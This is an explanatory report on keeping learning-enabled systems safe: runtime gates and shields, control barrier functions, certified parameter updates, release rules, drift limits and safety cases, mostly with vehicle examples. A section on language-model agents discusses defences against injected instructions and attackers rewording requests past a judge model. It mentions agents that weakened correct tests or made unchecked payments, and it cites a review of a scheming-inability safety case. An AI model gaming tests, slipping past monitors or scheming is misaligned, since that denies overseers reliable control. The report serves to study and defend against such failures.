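One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The program learns to save energy by choosing when to open the inlet valve, but the tank must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

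The shield comes from a 602-state game between the controller and an opponent that chooses the least favourable flows the model allows. The shield forbids an action only if the opponent could then force a violation. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the level can reach 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 before the valve may close again. If it opens at 94, the level can reach 100, which breaks the rule, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

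A shield can give the program a list of permitted actions or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. If the shield replaces unsafe choices, the program may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

The guarantee holds only if the tank behaves as modelled. If a faulty valve lets in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres can raise the level to 102. In the game, any behaviour that contradicts the model counts as a win for the controller, so the guarantee does not cover this case.

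### The barrier condition for a braking car

A Simplex monitor lets the car approach the lorry freely and then brakes as hard as possible. A control barrier function allows a more gradual response. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the gate limits how fast h may fall.

For the braking car, h can be the spare distance, meaning the distance d to the lorry minus the distance needed to stop:

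h = d − v²/(2b)

where v is the speed and b the maximum braking. With u for the acceleration, d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate u, so h changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v (1 + u/b)

The barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −k h

which means that the spare distance may shrink by at most a fraction k of itself per second, and so never falls below zero. Substituting and solving for u gives the highest acceleration that the gate permits:

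u ≤ −b + b k h / v

For a speed of 20 metres a second, b = 8 and k = 0.5, the limits are:

| Distance to the lorry (m) | Spare distance h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 60 | +4 |
| 65 | 40 | 0 |
| 45 | 20 | −4 |
| 25 | 0 | −8 |

A safety filter applies the permitted action closest to the proposed one. If the learned controller proposes to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared with the lorry 65 metres away, the filter changes the acceleration to 0. If the controller proposes to brake at 5 metres per second squared with the lorry 45 metres away, the filter does not change the proposal.

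At zero spare distance, the condition requires braking at 8, the most the car can deliver. Plain distance would not work as the function h, because it changes at the rate −v, which the present acceleration cannot immediately alter, so the condition would not constrain how hard the car brakes. For complex machines, the hard part is finding an h for which some available action always satisfies the condition.

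A predictive safety filter simulates the fallback and, among the actions that keep the simulated recovery safe, chooses the one closest to the action the learned component proposed. It does not need a formula for the safe region.

Engineers disagree about whether filters or switches work more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues say that switching can cause chatter, a rapid alternation between controllers that wears out machinery. They say barrier-based filters avoid chatter but need more computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter as a drawback of filters and recommends Simplex for systems with little computing power.

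### Trials at high speed

In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022), a pilot flew a racing drone at 104 km/h towards an invisible barrier 40 metres from its starting point and tried to push through it. A barrier-function filter stopped the drone 1.7 metres short. In another test, the drone fell at 60 km/h towards a barrier half a metre above the ground, and the filter stopped it at 1.8 metres.

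In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) tested a safety filter on a full-size car driven close to the limit of its tyres' grip. In some sessions a professional driver deliberately approached the edge of the course, and in others an autonomous racing controller drove. The car stayed within the boundaries in every session, at accelerations of up to about 0.99 g.

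The researchers counted the car as "within the boundaries" if its centre of gravity was, with no allowance for the car's width, so a wheel could cross the line without counting as a failure. Their filter is also a neural network, because the exact safe region of a car with eight state variables is hard to compute. At each step it scores 129 possible inputs and selects the permitted one closest to the driver's. If none is permitted, a learned recovery policy takes over. Sahin and colleagues call the result an uncertified certificate. It stays fixed in use, but the case for its safety rests more on tests than on proof.

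### A gate that the learned component can wear down

A learned planner often makes many proposals, for example by trying again after a rejection or by generating fifty plans and using the first that passes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeated proposals can defeat a gate that looks reliable on each one.

Suppose the gate wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time and its errors on different proposals are independent. If every proposal is unsafe, the chance that at least one of k gets through is

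1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

which is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50. The planner doesn't have to be malicious, because it only needs to keep trying.

The increase depends on how the errors are related. If the gate makes the same mistake about every proposal, perhaps because its estimate of the car's position is wrong, ten attempts are no more dangerous than one. If nobody knows how the errors are related, the guaranteed limit for k proposals is k × 5%, which reaches 100% at 20 proposals.

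This problem affects any gate that scores proposals one at a time with a learned model, a random simulation or a statistical test. A tester who gives such a gate one unsafe action per situation will measure 5% and miss the problem.

#### Certifying a set of actions

Wan and colleagues address this by having the gate work out which actions are permitted without relying on the planner's proposals. Suppose the sensors show that the lorry is between 60 and 70 metres away and the car's speed is between 19 and 21 metres per second. The worst case is 60 metres and 21 metres per second, for which the barrier condition permits an acceleration of at most −1.8 metres per second squared. The gate then admits any proposal that brakes at least that hard. However many proposals the planner makes, an unsafe one gets through only if the true distance or speed lies outside the measured range, or the model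 of the car is wrong.

They prove that, for the least favourable planner, the probability of executing an unsafe proposal equals the probability that the permitted set contains an unsafe action. Such a planner knows the true state and deliberately chooses the worst action in the set. The proof makes no assumption about the planner, so the planner may change at any time. A poor planner causes more rejections and more use of the fallback, but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

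The guarantee holds only if the planner cannot bypass the gate. The planner must be able to command the brakes and motors only through the gate, and none of its outputs may enlarge the permitted set. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gate that skips its check when the planner reports high confidence. Such a gate would never check a planner that always reports high confidence.

#### Adding up the risk over an hour

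Over T decisions, the probability of a violation is at most

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

where each α is the risk that the permitted set contains an unsafe action at that step, and η is the risk that the fallback or the design-time analysis is flawed. A gate that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. A risk of one in a million per decision therefore allows up to 3.6% per hour, before adding η. To meet civil aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, the risk per decision would have to be below about 3 in 100 trillion, which no test could demonstrate.

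The total can be much smaller if the gate calculates the permitted set by a fixed procedure, so that the only random error is in the state estimate. Engineers can then use a range that contains the true state throughout the hour with, say, 99.99% probability. The hour's risk is then 0.01% plus η, however many decisions it includes. This range is wider, so the gate rejects more proposals.

The range must also cover all the measured quantities together. If thirteen separate ranges each contain the true value 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all thirteen do so at once only 51% of the time.

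Wan and colleagues' results are purely mathematical. They assume that engineers can already say which actions are safe in each state and have a fallback that works.

### When two situations look the same

A gate can't always find out what it needs to know. Suppose a car's sensors detect a cardboard box on the road. If the box is empty, driving over it is safer than swerving, but if it is full of bricks, driving over it is dangerous. Let α be the probability that the gate permits driving on when the box is full, β the probability that it forbids driving on when the box is empty, and δ a measure of how well the sensors distinguish the two cases, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Wan and colleagues prove that

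α + β + δ ≥ 1

The gate permits driving on with probability α when the box is full and 1 − β when the box is empty. Its information differs by at most δ between the two cases, so 1 − β is at most α + δ, which gives the inequality.

If the two boxes look identical, δ is 0. A gate that lets the car hit a full box at most 1% of the time must then also stop the car at least 99% of the time when the box is empty. For both error rates to be 1%, δ has to be at least 0.98. A better algorithm cannot overcome this limit, because the sensors don't provide the information needed to tell the boxes apart.

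The system can still be safe if it doesn't have to tell the two cases apart. Engineers might keep it off roads where such boxes occur, or it might choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as slowing down early. If no such action exists, the fallback has to take over.

### A plant model that goes out of date

The gate needs a model of the plant, the physical system under control. This model can become wrong even if the gate never changes. On packed snow, the car in the braking example might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and need 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A gate that still uses a figure of 8 lets the car continue at full speed 65 metres from the lorry, when a collision is already unavoidable.

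In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) report a milder version of this problem with a heavy truck. Their model left out some of the complicated behaviour of the braking system, and in experiments the truck was less safe than the theory predicted. They measured the discrepancy and redesigned the filter to allow for it, after which it met the requirement.

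The effect of a limited error can be calculated in advance. Suppose the brakes always deliver 1 metre per second squared less than the filter commands. The spare distance then satisfies only

dh/dt ≥ −k h − v/b

and can fall to −v/(k b), which is −5 metres for the car in the example. An extra margin of 5 metres would compensate. But the calculation works only if someone knows how large the error can get.

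If a designer assumed the worst grip and set b to 2, the filter would block acceleration from 140 metres away instead of 65, which would make the car very slow on a dry road. Sahin and colleagues give their filter the grip as an input, so a new estimate changes the safe region without retraining. In simulation, one filter worked for friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0 when given the correct value. If the estimate is too high, the filter can classify an unrecoverable state as recoverable.

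One advantage of a plant model over a learned component is that its errors show up quickly. The gate predicts where the car will be in a tenth of a second, the sensors soon measure where it actually is, and a statistical alarm can monitor the difference. But a car responds to gentle driving in much the same way on ice as on dry tarmac, so the prediction may look accurate until the first hard stop, when accuracy matters most.

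### Rules for language-model agents

When an agent calls software tools, the obvious place for a safeguard is between the model and the tools. AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun published in 2025, lets developers write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule might require the user's approval before an agent deletes files. In their tests, such rules prevented unsafe actions by coding agents in more than 90% of cases and stopped all hazardous actions in simulated robot tasks.

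CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, protects agents against instructions that attackers hide in emails or web pages. One model plans the steps from the user's request alone. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against fixed rules. On the AgentDojo benchmark, agents completed 77% of tasks with this protection and 84% without any defence, a fairly small loss in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack.

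The experiments on agents' notes described earlier show both the strength and the limits of such rules. A payment system that itself required a person's approval would have stopped the unchecked payments, whatever the notes contained. A rule against editing software tests would have stopped agents from weakening correct tests, but also from repairing outdated ones. To block only the harmful edits, the safeguard would need a way to determine whether the test or the program was wrong.

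A language model can do many kinds of harm without calling a tool. CaMeL can prevent an injected instruction from making an agent send a file to a stranger, but it can't ensure that a summary of an email is accurate. Nobody has a formula for which sentences are misleading, manipulative or bad medical advice, so a gate can't certify a set of replies as safe the way it can certify a range of accelerations.

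Wan and colleagues' inequality seems to apply here too, although they wrote it for physical systems. A nurse and a would-be poisoner can ask about the lethal dose of a drug in the same words. If the gate can use only the text, δ is 0, and a gate that refuses 99% of poisoners must also refuse 99% of nurses. It could do better only with information from outside the conversation, such as a verified hospital account.

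Developers often use a second language model to judge the first one's outputs. The judge can catch harms that no simple rule captures, but it is also a learned component, and it scores each output separately. If it misses 5% of harmful outputs, an attacker who keeps rewording the request can eventually get one through.

Robots that run on language models are easier to limit with a fixed safeguard, because their actions are ultimately physical. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose that such models should interpret scenes and suggest plans but never control the machine directly. A Simplex layer would make the final decision on each action. The paper is a research agenda and reports no measurements of such a system. It also acknowledges that the rules would refer to objects such as pedestrians, which a neural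 network has to recognise first. If the network labels a pedestrian as a shadow, a rule against driving towards pedestrians will not protect that person, so the safety case still depends partly on the learned component.

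## Can learning be confined to changes known to be safe?

A gate limits what a learned component can do, but it doesn't stop the component from getting worse, and no gate can check an output such as a medical answer. Developers can instead control the learning itself. The simplest policy is to forbid learning in operation. Developers collect data from the field, train a new version offline and test it before release. Every deployed copy then stays frozen until the next release.

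Freezing a model prevents it from adapting when conditions change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant trained in January that has no information about a library released in March and repeats the same mistake however often a team corrects it. More frequent releases shorten the delay, but each needs its own tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is the loss of certification, not the computing time. The benchmark report, security review, integration tests and any external sign-off all refer to one exact set of stored numbers.

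Researchers have therefore tried to work out in advance which changes to those numbers would be harmless.

### A region of safe parameters

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and computes f(x) = wx for inputs from 0 to 2. Its output must never exceed 3 in size. The largest possible size is 2|w|, so every w from −1.5 to 1.5 meets the requirement. If w is 1 and training would raise it to 1.8, the system sets it to 1.5, the nearest permitted value. Nobody has to test the result or inspect the training data, because the check already covered every value in the range.

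Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, extend this idea to neural networks. Let θ be the model's parameters, M an update procedure and D′ the new data. Let φ measure how badly the model does on an input x with correct answer y, so that lower is better. M is a safe update mechanism if

E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ for every possible D′

where E is the average over the data distribution of the earlier task and δ is the worst average that anyone will accept. "Every possible D′" includes data that an attacker has chosen. The existing model must already meet the limit, since D′ might be empty. A procedure that never changes anything also qualifies, so the definition alone does not make a model useful.

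To allow some learning, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a locally invariant domain, a connected region around θ in which every set of parameters meets the limit. Any training method can then propose an update. If the update falls outside the region, the system projects it to the nearest point inside. Enlarging the region never removes an option, so they look for the largest region they can certify.

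After a second task, the model has to stay in the intersection of two regions, and each further task either shrinks the permitted region or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the one-parameter model must now also give an output of at least 2 when x is 2, which requires w to be at least 1. The permitted range shrinks to between 1 and 1.5. If a third task would work best with w at 0.4, the closest permitted value is 1.

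### Boxes, and what they leave out

The exact safe region of a neural network has a complicated shape that nobody can compute. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues approximate it with simpler shapes that fit inside it. One such shape is a box, which gives each parameter its own lower and upper limit, so projection moves any out-of-range parameter to its nearest limit.

Boxes can exclude many safe updates. Suppose f(x) = (a + b)x, with the same limit of 3 on the output. The model is safe when a + b lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The largest box centred on zero lets a and b each vary between −0.75 and 0.75. An update to a = 2 and b = −1 would be safe, because the sum is 1, but the box cuts it back to 0.75 and −0.75. A zonotope, a symmetrical shape that can have slanted sides, could allow one parameter to rise as the other falls. The paper's framework permits zonotopes, but its worked-out algorithm uses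 boxes.

To certify a box, the method passes ranges of numbers through the network. Suppose a network first computes h = wx and then y = vh. If x is 2, w lies between 0.5 and 1, and v lies between 1 and 1.5, then h lies between 1 and 2 and y between 1 and 3. For a classifier, the method counts an example as correct only if the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

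The ranges can be much too wide. If a later layer computes h − h, the result is always zero, but the method treats the two copies of h as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

The search alternates between enlarging the box and penalising it when the guaranteed accuracy is too low. The largest box was not the most useful. In one run, the search kept widening the limits on parameters that hardly mattered while nearly freezing those that the next task needed, and the best boxes for learning appeared early. The program therefore saves boxes as it searches and later uses the one closest to a proposed update or the one that gives the best results on the new data.

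### The finite-sample guarantee

Nobody knows the true average of φ, so engineers have to estimate it from N held-out examples. If φ is an error rate, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the limit δ holds with confidence 1 − β when

measured error ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

To guarantee at most 10% errors with 95% confidence, the measured error must be at most 6.1% with 1,000 examples or 8.8% with 10,000.

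The guarantee can cover every model in the box if engineers use the worst-case error over the box for each example. But they must fix the box before drawing the sample. If they use that sample to shape the box or to pick the best of ten saved boxes, they need fresh data or a stricter calculation.

Hoeffding's inequality is also poorly suited to rare failures. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, it requires about 150 million examples, even if the measured error is zero. The formula for failure-free tests requires only about 30,000, provided that no model in the box could fail on any of them.

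### How well do certified models learn?

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) had already confined a network to boxes. Its method, InterContiNet, starts with a large box and shrinks it until the network reaches a chosen guaranteed accuracy. The paper compared InterContiNet with several methods that offer no guarantee, including the two in the table below. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Learning without forgetting (LwF) trains the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs on the new data.

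The tests divided the ten classes in each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), into five tasks of two classes each. In the first setting, the system was told which task each image belonged to. In the second, it answered the same two-way question about new kinds of image. In the third and hardest, it had to choose among all ten classes. The table gives average accuracy after all five tasks.

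| Test | EWC | LwF | InterContiNet | Trained on all the data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task known | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| MNIST, same question | 76.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, all classes | 18.9% | 49.4% | 40.7% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, task known | 67.3% | 93.0% | 72.6% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, same question | 70.3% | 77.0% | 69.5% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | 11.8% | 13.9% | 19.1% | 82.7% |

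InterContiNet mostly performed about as well as EWC, so its guarantee reduced performance little compared with that method. However, LwF did better in four of the six tests, which suggests that preserving a model's outputs often works better than preserving its parameters. When the model had to choose among all ten classes, every method did far worse than training on all the data at once. A developer who has the resources to retrain from scratch and test again will usually get a better model that way.

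InterContiNet also performed much better than its guarantee. With the guarantee set to 5% of the original accuracy, the network still classified more than 90% of the first task's images correctly. The guarantee is based on training data, so it may not hold for new images.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues repeated such tests with their own method. Over 100 runs on MNIST, its average results were competitive with those of the uncertified methods, and its guarantees were less prone to collapse than InterContiNet's. Computing the safe region took 13 seconds, compared with 52 for InterContiNet. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy was higher than that of the other methods when the question stayed the same, although its guaranteed minimum was lower than the accuracy the uncertified methods achieved.

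The safe region sometimes left very little room to learn. In one MNIST experiment, a network confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Using a small sample of that task to decide which parameters to leave free raised accuracy to 73%. Knowing what the system will have to learn next therefore helps, but systems usually learn in operation because nobody knows this in advance.

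In the hate-speech experiments, the researchers took text representations from five companies' models and trained a single layer on top of each to recognise hate speech in one dataset. They certified a region for that layer, then updated it on five other datasets. The multilingual experiments did the same for a classifier of English reviews that then had to learn other languages. The updated classifiers kept useful guarantees on the original task, and their results on the new one were often close to those of an EWC baseline and sometimes better. However, the baseline in each set of experiments used only one company's representation. A certified classifier could have beaten it because its underlying model was better, so the comparison does not isolate the guarantee's effect on performance.

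### What the guarantee does not cover

The hate-speech and multilingual experiments did not change the language model itself. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges become looser as networks get deeper and wider. In a deep network, the early layers may be effectively frozen, so that only the last ones can learn. Nobody has shown that the method could certify useful changes throughout a large language model.

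The guarantee also covers only an average over the earlier data. Suppose a pedestrian detector may miss at most 5% of pedestrians, and 4% of the pedestrians in the data appear in fog. After an update, the detector could miss every pedestrian in fog and still meet the limit if it missed almost none in clear weather. Engineers could set a separate limit for fog, but only if they had thought of fog and had enough foggy examples. If the surroundings change, the model can keep its certified accuracy on the old data while failing on the new.

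*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids averaging by certifying the action in every dangerous situation on a list. It uses reinforcement learning in small grid worlds such as Frozen Lake, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. Engineers list every position next to a hole and mark which moves are safe. The method then finds a box of parameters in which the safe moves always have enough combined probability. If two moves are safe, their total must exceed 2/3. At least one of them then has a probability above 1/3, while any unsafe move has less than 1/3, so an agent that always takes its most probable move will choose a safe one.

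The researchers then moved the holes and let the agent learn the new map. The table shows what happened when the agent returned to the old map.

| Training on the new map | Dangerous positions handled safely on the old map | Safe trips on the old map |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% |
| Confined to the box | 100% | 100% |

All three agents reached the goal every time on the new map, so the restriction did not reduce performance there. It reduced performance slightly on a larger, 8 × 8 map. The proof requires a finite list of situations and does not cover holes that exist only on the new map. It also doesn't ensure that the box contains a policy that completes the task. In one of the ten runs, the confined agent stayed safe on the old map but no longer reached the goal.

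### Accepting a new version only on strong evidence

Engineers can also let training go anywhere and judge the result afterwards. In reinforcement learning, *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) defines safe policy improvement by the condition

Pr(V(new) ≥ V(old) − ζ) > 1 − α

where V is a policy's expected performance, ζ a tolerated loss and α the accepted risk of error. In high-confidence policy improvement, which Philip Thomas and colleagues published in 2015, a program estimates the new policy's performance from recordings of the old one. It adopts the new policy only if a cautious lower estimate beats the baseline. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) tested a related method on artificial data. Over more than 2,000 repetitions, it adopted a worse policy at most 5% of the time.

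In a variant described in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), the new policy copies the old one's probability for any action with too few recorded examples in a given situation. If the data include only three stops in fog, for example, a braking policy keeps braking in fog as before. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the system slowest to learn about rare dangers.

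*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies high-confidence improvement to automated driving and expects performance to rise from one version to the next. The guarantee is weaker than it may look, because the lower estimate of a new policy's performance comes from bootstrapping, which resamples the recorded data. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls such methods only "semi-safe" because they rely on an assumption that is reasonable but false. The driving method also compares the lower estimate with a plain estimate of the current policy's performance, which has its own errors. As with repeated proposals to a gate, a small risk of error in each decision adds up over many updates.

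#### "No harm found" is not enough

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two rules for releasing new versions of classifiers and similar models. The first releases the new version unless a test finds significant harm. The second releases it only if the data show that performance has not dropped by more than a set tolerance on any slice, such as a language or group of customers. Otherwise, the old version stays.

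In a simulation with 32 slices and 512 examples per slice, the new version was worse on one slice by slightly more than the tolerance. It passed the "no significant harm" rule in 99.7% of trials and the stricter rule in 2.6%. Harm is harder to detect with less data, which makes the "no significant harm" rule easier to pass.

The stricter rule may reject good updates for years. In experiments with real digit images, it rejected every new model, even those with better average accuracy, because there was too little data. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the paper's formula requires about 85,000 examples per slice for a 90% chance of accepting a new version that is exactly as good as the old one on all 32 slices. A sharper statistical test would need fewer, but most developers would still struggle to collect enough.

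Comparing the old and new versions' answers can greatly reduce the number of labels (known correct answers) needed to approve an update. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that if two versions differ on 0.5% of inputs, the new one's error rate can be at most 0.5 percentage points higher. On replayed data, this limit was enough to approve 56% of harmless updates without any labels. For updates that did need labels, the method used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when labelling inputs at random. The guarantee does not apply to open-ended text that a judge has to rate.

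### Limits on drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes keeping a model that learns in use within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, and evaluating it again if it exceeds that distance. In January 2026 the Initiative described this idea as not fully developed. Researchers have since tested parts of it.

In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) measure drift outside an area that the developer declares before training. For example, a medical update is allowed to change medical answers, but any changed answer elsewhere counts as leakage. They updated models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tested them mainly on multiple-choice questions.

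Ordinary updates changed many answers outside their intended subject. A medical update to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed 22.1% of its medical answers and 9.9% of its other answers. Accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, so a test of average accuracy would have missed the unintended changes. Another update was supposed to teach the model to classify science news as business. Business was always option C in the training questions, and the model began choosing C in unrelated questions. Its accuracy outside news classification fell by 10.5 points.

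Training the updated model to match the old model's decisions on a sample of unlabelled questions cut leakage three- to sevenfold for several kinds of update. Usama and Qadir could then use a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled questions to certify that leakage was below 5%. Like LwF, this training method preserves outputs instead of parameters. It kept large intended improvements, but one of two models lost part of a small gain in medical accuracy.

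They also prove a limit on drift over a series of updates. Let L(t) be the share of all inputs that update t changes outside its declared area. After T updates, the share of inputs outside all the declared areas on which the latest model differs from the original is at most

L(1) + L(2) + … + L(T)

The certificates remained valid over four updates. But if each update is allowed to leak up to 5%, the combined limit reaches 100% after 20 updates, so at some point engineers have to re-evaluate the whole model.

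A 5% limit is far too loose for most safety functions. Processing the same questions in different batches changed 0.7% of the Qwen model's answers even without an update, and no certificate could go below that figure. Repeatable arithmetic should remove this obstacle. In open-ended chat, different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of replies, and no update received a certificate.

A trigger for re-evaluation doesn't need a precise drift bound. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) studies models that stand in for experiments, and finds that its worst-case bound was uninformative at every level of drift tested, although the actual harm grew gradually. The paper recommends treating an approval as void once conditions drift, and re-evaluating the model before approving it again. This is practical if re-evaluation takes few resources, as it did in that study.

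### Separating stable parts from changeable ones

Another Oxford proposal is to keep safety behaviour in components that never change and let other components learn. Controller D would fit this design if its averaging rule stayed fixed and only its threshold could change, within tested limits.

Some neural networks already work this way. Wołczyk and colleagues mention methods that reserve separate parameters for each task, so a new task can't overwrite an old one. These methods need to know which task an input belongs to, and a car can't rely on someone telling it whether the next scene is a winter one. The experiments on CIFAR-10, hate speech and reviews were simpler because they froze most of the network and updated only its final layer or layers. They show that a system like this can learn something new and keep a guaranteed accuracy on old data. Freezing the rest of the network did not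 guarantee this on its own, because the final layer determines the answer, so the researchers also had to restrict how that layer could change.

For language models, separating safety behaviour from everything else is still a proposal. Refusals depend on parameters that also serve other functions, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The Oxford post suggests checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal are intact. This could be faster than testing thousands of prompts and might reveal damage before behaviour changes, but the post acknowledges that there are no mature methods for tracking such mechanisms through learning.

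### Rollback

Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a new one causes trouble. Companies already do this, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but automatic rollback is less common.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues built such a system in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026). It requests correct answers for a random sample of recent cases and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the current error rate. While the bound is acceptable, the system makes only small corrections. Otherwise it stops answering or hands cases to a person, then rolls back or retrains. A waiting period between major interventions prevents it from switching back and forth. In tests on hospital tissue images, pictures in different styles and artificial data, it almost never operated above the permitted error rate without a fallback, and it did better than scheduled retraining or constant adaptation. The tests used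 replayed data streams, so they don't show how well handing cases to real staff would work.

To roll back a fleet of cars that have each adjusted their own thresholds, the manufacturer needs a saved state for every car or has to reset them all to the factory setting. An agent restored to its old weights can still read the notes that the faulty version wrote, so those notes may have to be deleted too.

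Rollback also works only if the update caused the problem. Zhang and colleagues can treat the old model as acceptable without testing it, because their rule requires only that performance not fall below the old model's. But if the roads have changed since engineers approved it, the old model may be just as dangerous as the new one.

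## How can a safety case be kept valid during operation?

Rollback and certified updates both rely on an earlier approval, but the reasons for that approval, which the safety case sets out, can stop being true even if the system does not change. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the definition in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, under which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". If the environment changes, the safety case may no longer apply, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

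### Claims, assumptions and evidence

Engineers usually lay out a safety case as a tree. The claim at the top, such as "this van does not hit stationary vehicles", rests on more specific claims, and the most specific ones rest on evidence such as test results. Assumptions state the conditions under which the evidence is valid. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that claims near the bottom fail more often than the top one, because safety margins and backup mechanisms stop most small failures from becoming accidents. A fleet can therefore operate for months without an accident even though one of the assumptions in its safety case is false.

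An accident-free record can encourage people to reduce safety margins. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes an aircraft that taxis using a neural network to estimate its position on the runway. On wide, dry runways, operators might allow it to stray further from the centre line so that it clears the runway sooner. If no accident follows, they might then relax another limit, a process aviation engineers call practical drift.

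Counting accidents reveals problems too late, so UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator tests a particular claim in the safety case by comparing a measurement with a threshold. Lagging indicators count past harm, and leading indicators count warning signs such as unexpected emergency stops. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. If a measurement violates its threshold, the claim is false, but a claim can also be false when the measurement stays within the threshold.

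Denney and Pai add an exposure, the amount of operation over which they measure. One of their indicators allows at most one sideways runway overrun in a million taxi operations. For a set of conditions that covers a tenth of operations, they reduce the exposure to 100,000. This seems to give those conditions the entire allowance, since ten such sets, each allowed one overrun, would together permit ten in a million operations.

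### One braking claim through a winter

Suppose a driverless delivery van uses controller A, and its safety case claims that the van can stop for a stationary lorry from 36 km/h, or 10 metres a second. With five readings a second, the van moves 2 metres between readings. The average of three readings is therefore 2 metres more than the current distance to the lorry, and the van can travel almost 2 metres further before the next reading takes the average below 11 metres and triggers the brakes. This leaves at least 7 metres for braking. (The earlier figure of 48 km/h ignored this delay.) If the brakes slow the van by at least 7.5 metres per second squared, it needs at most 10²/(2 × 7.5) = 6.7 metres to stop.

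The engineers monitor the assumption about the brakes. Their indicator allows at most one hard stop in 1,000 to be weaker than 7.5. In November they find 14 weaker stops, the weakest at 5. A van that brakes at 5 needs 10 metres to stop, so the claim is false. No van has hit anything, but only because every obstacle happened to be far enough away.

| Claim | Evidence | Status in November |
|---|---|---|
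| The sensor measures distance correctly | Track tests in summer | Uncertain |
| Controller A brakes when the average falls below 11 metres | Tests of the program | Valid |
| The brakes slow the van by at least 7.5 m/s² | Brake tests in summer | Suspended |
| The van stops in time from 36 km/h | The three claims above | Suspended |

The operator immediately limits the vans to 30 km/h. At that speed the brakes come on with at least 7.7 metres left, and a van that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 6.9 metres to stop. This interim limit assumes that the vans always brake at 5 m/s² or more, so a single weaker stop would mean taking them off the road.

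The engineers then trace the weak stops to worn tyres on cold, wet roads. They fit new tyres, repeat the brake tests near freezing and check the sensor in frost, but they don't need to retest the program. If the new tyres reach 7.5 only above 3 °C, the restored claim covers 36 km/h above that temperature and 30 km/h below it. They could instead make controller A brake earlier, but that would change the program and require new tests, including a count of needless stops.

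The indicator could still miss an icy bridge if no van has yet braked hard on it. The larger the fleet, the sooner a van will have to brake hard there, so the time available for a response depends partly on fleet size. Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from lowering speeds and closing areas to grounding the fleet. They also propose indicators for the process itself. For example, if a second violation occurs before engineers have finished analysing the first, the operator should restrict the vehicles at once.

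### Events that should reopen the argument

Some changes call for a review even if no measurement has changed yet. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists fine-tuning, a recalibrated sensor, a different payload, a changed cloud service, new users and newly discovered hazards, among others. Small changes may need only targeted regression tests, while a change to a robot's body or to what it may physically do can require a new evaluation of the whole system.

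The same applies to language models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a model is not capable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals of its own. Fine-tuning the model or improving the software around it could give it that capability, which would invalidate the argument even before the model misbehaved. The review says that an operational safety case should name the model version, deployment and capability levels it covers, and the events that require a new assessment.

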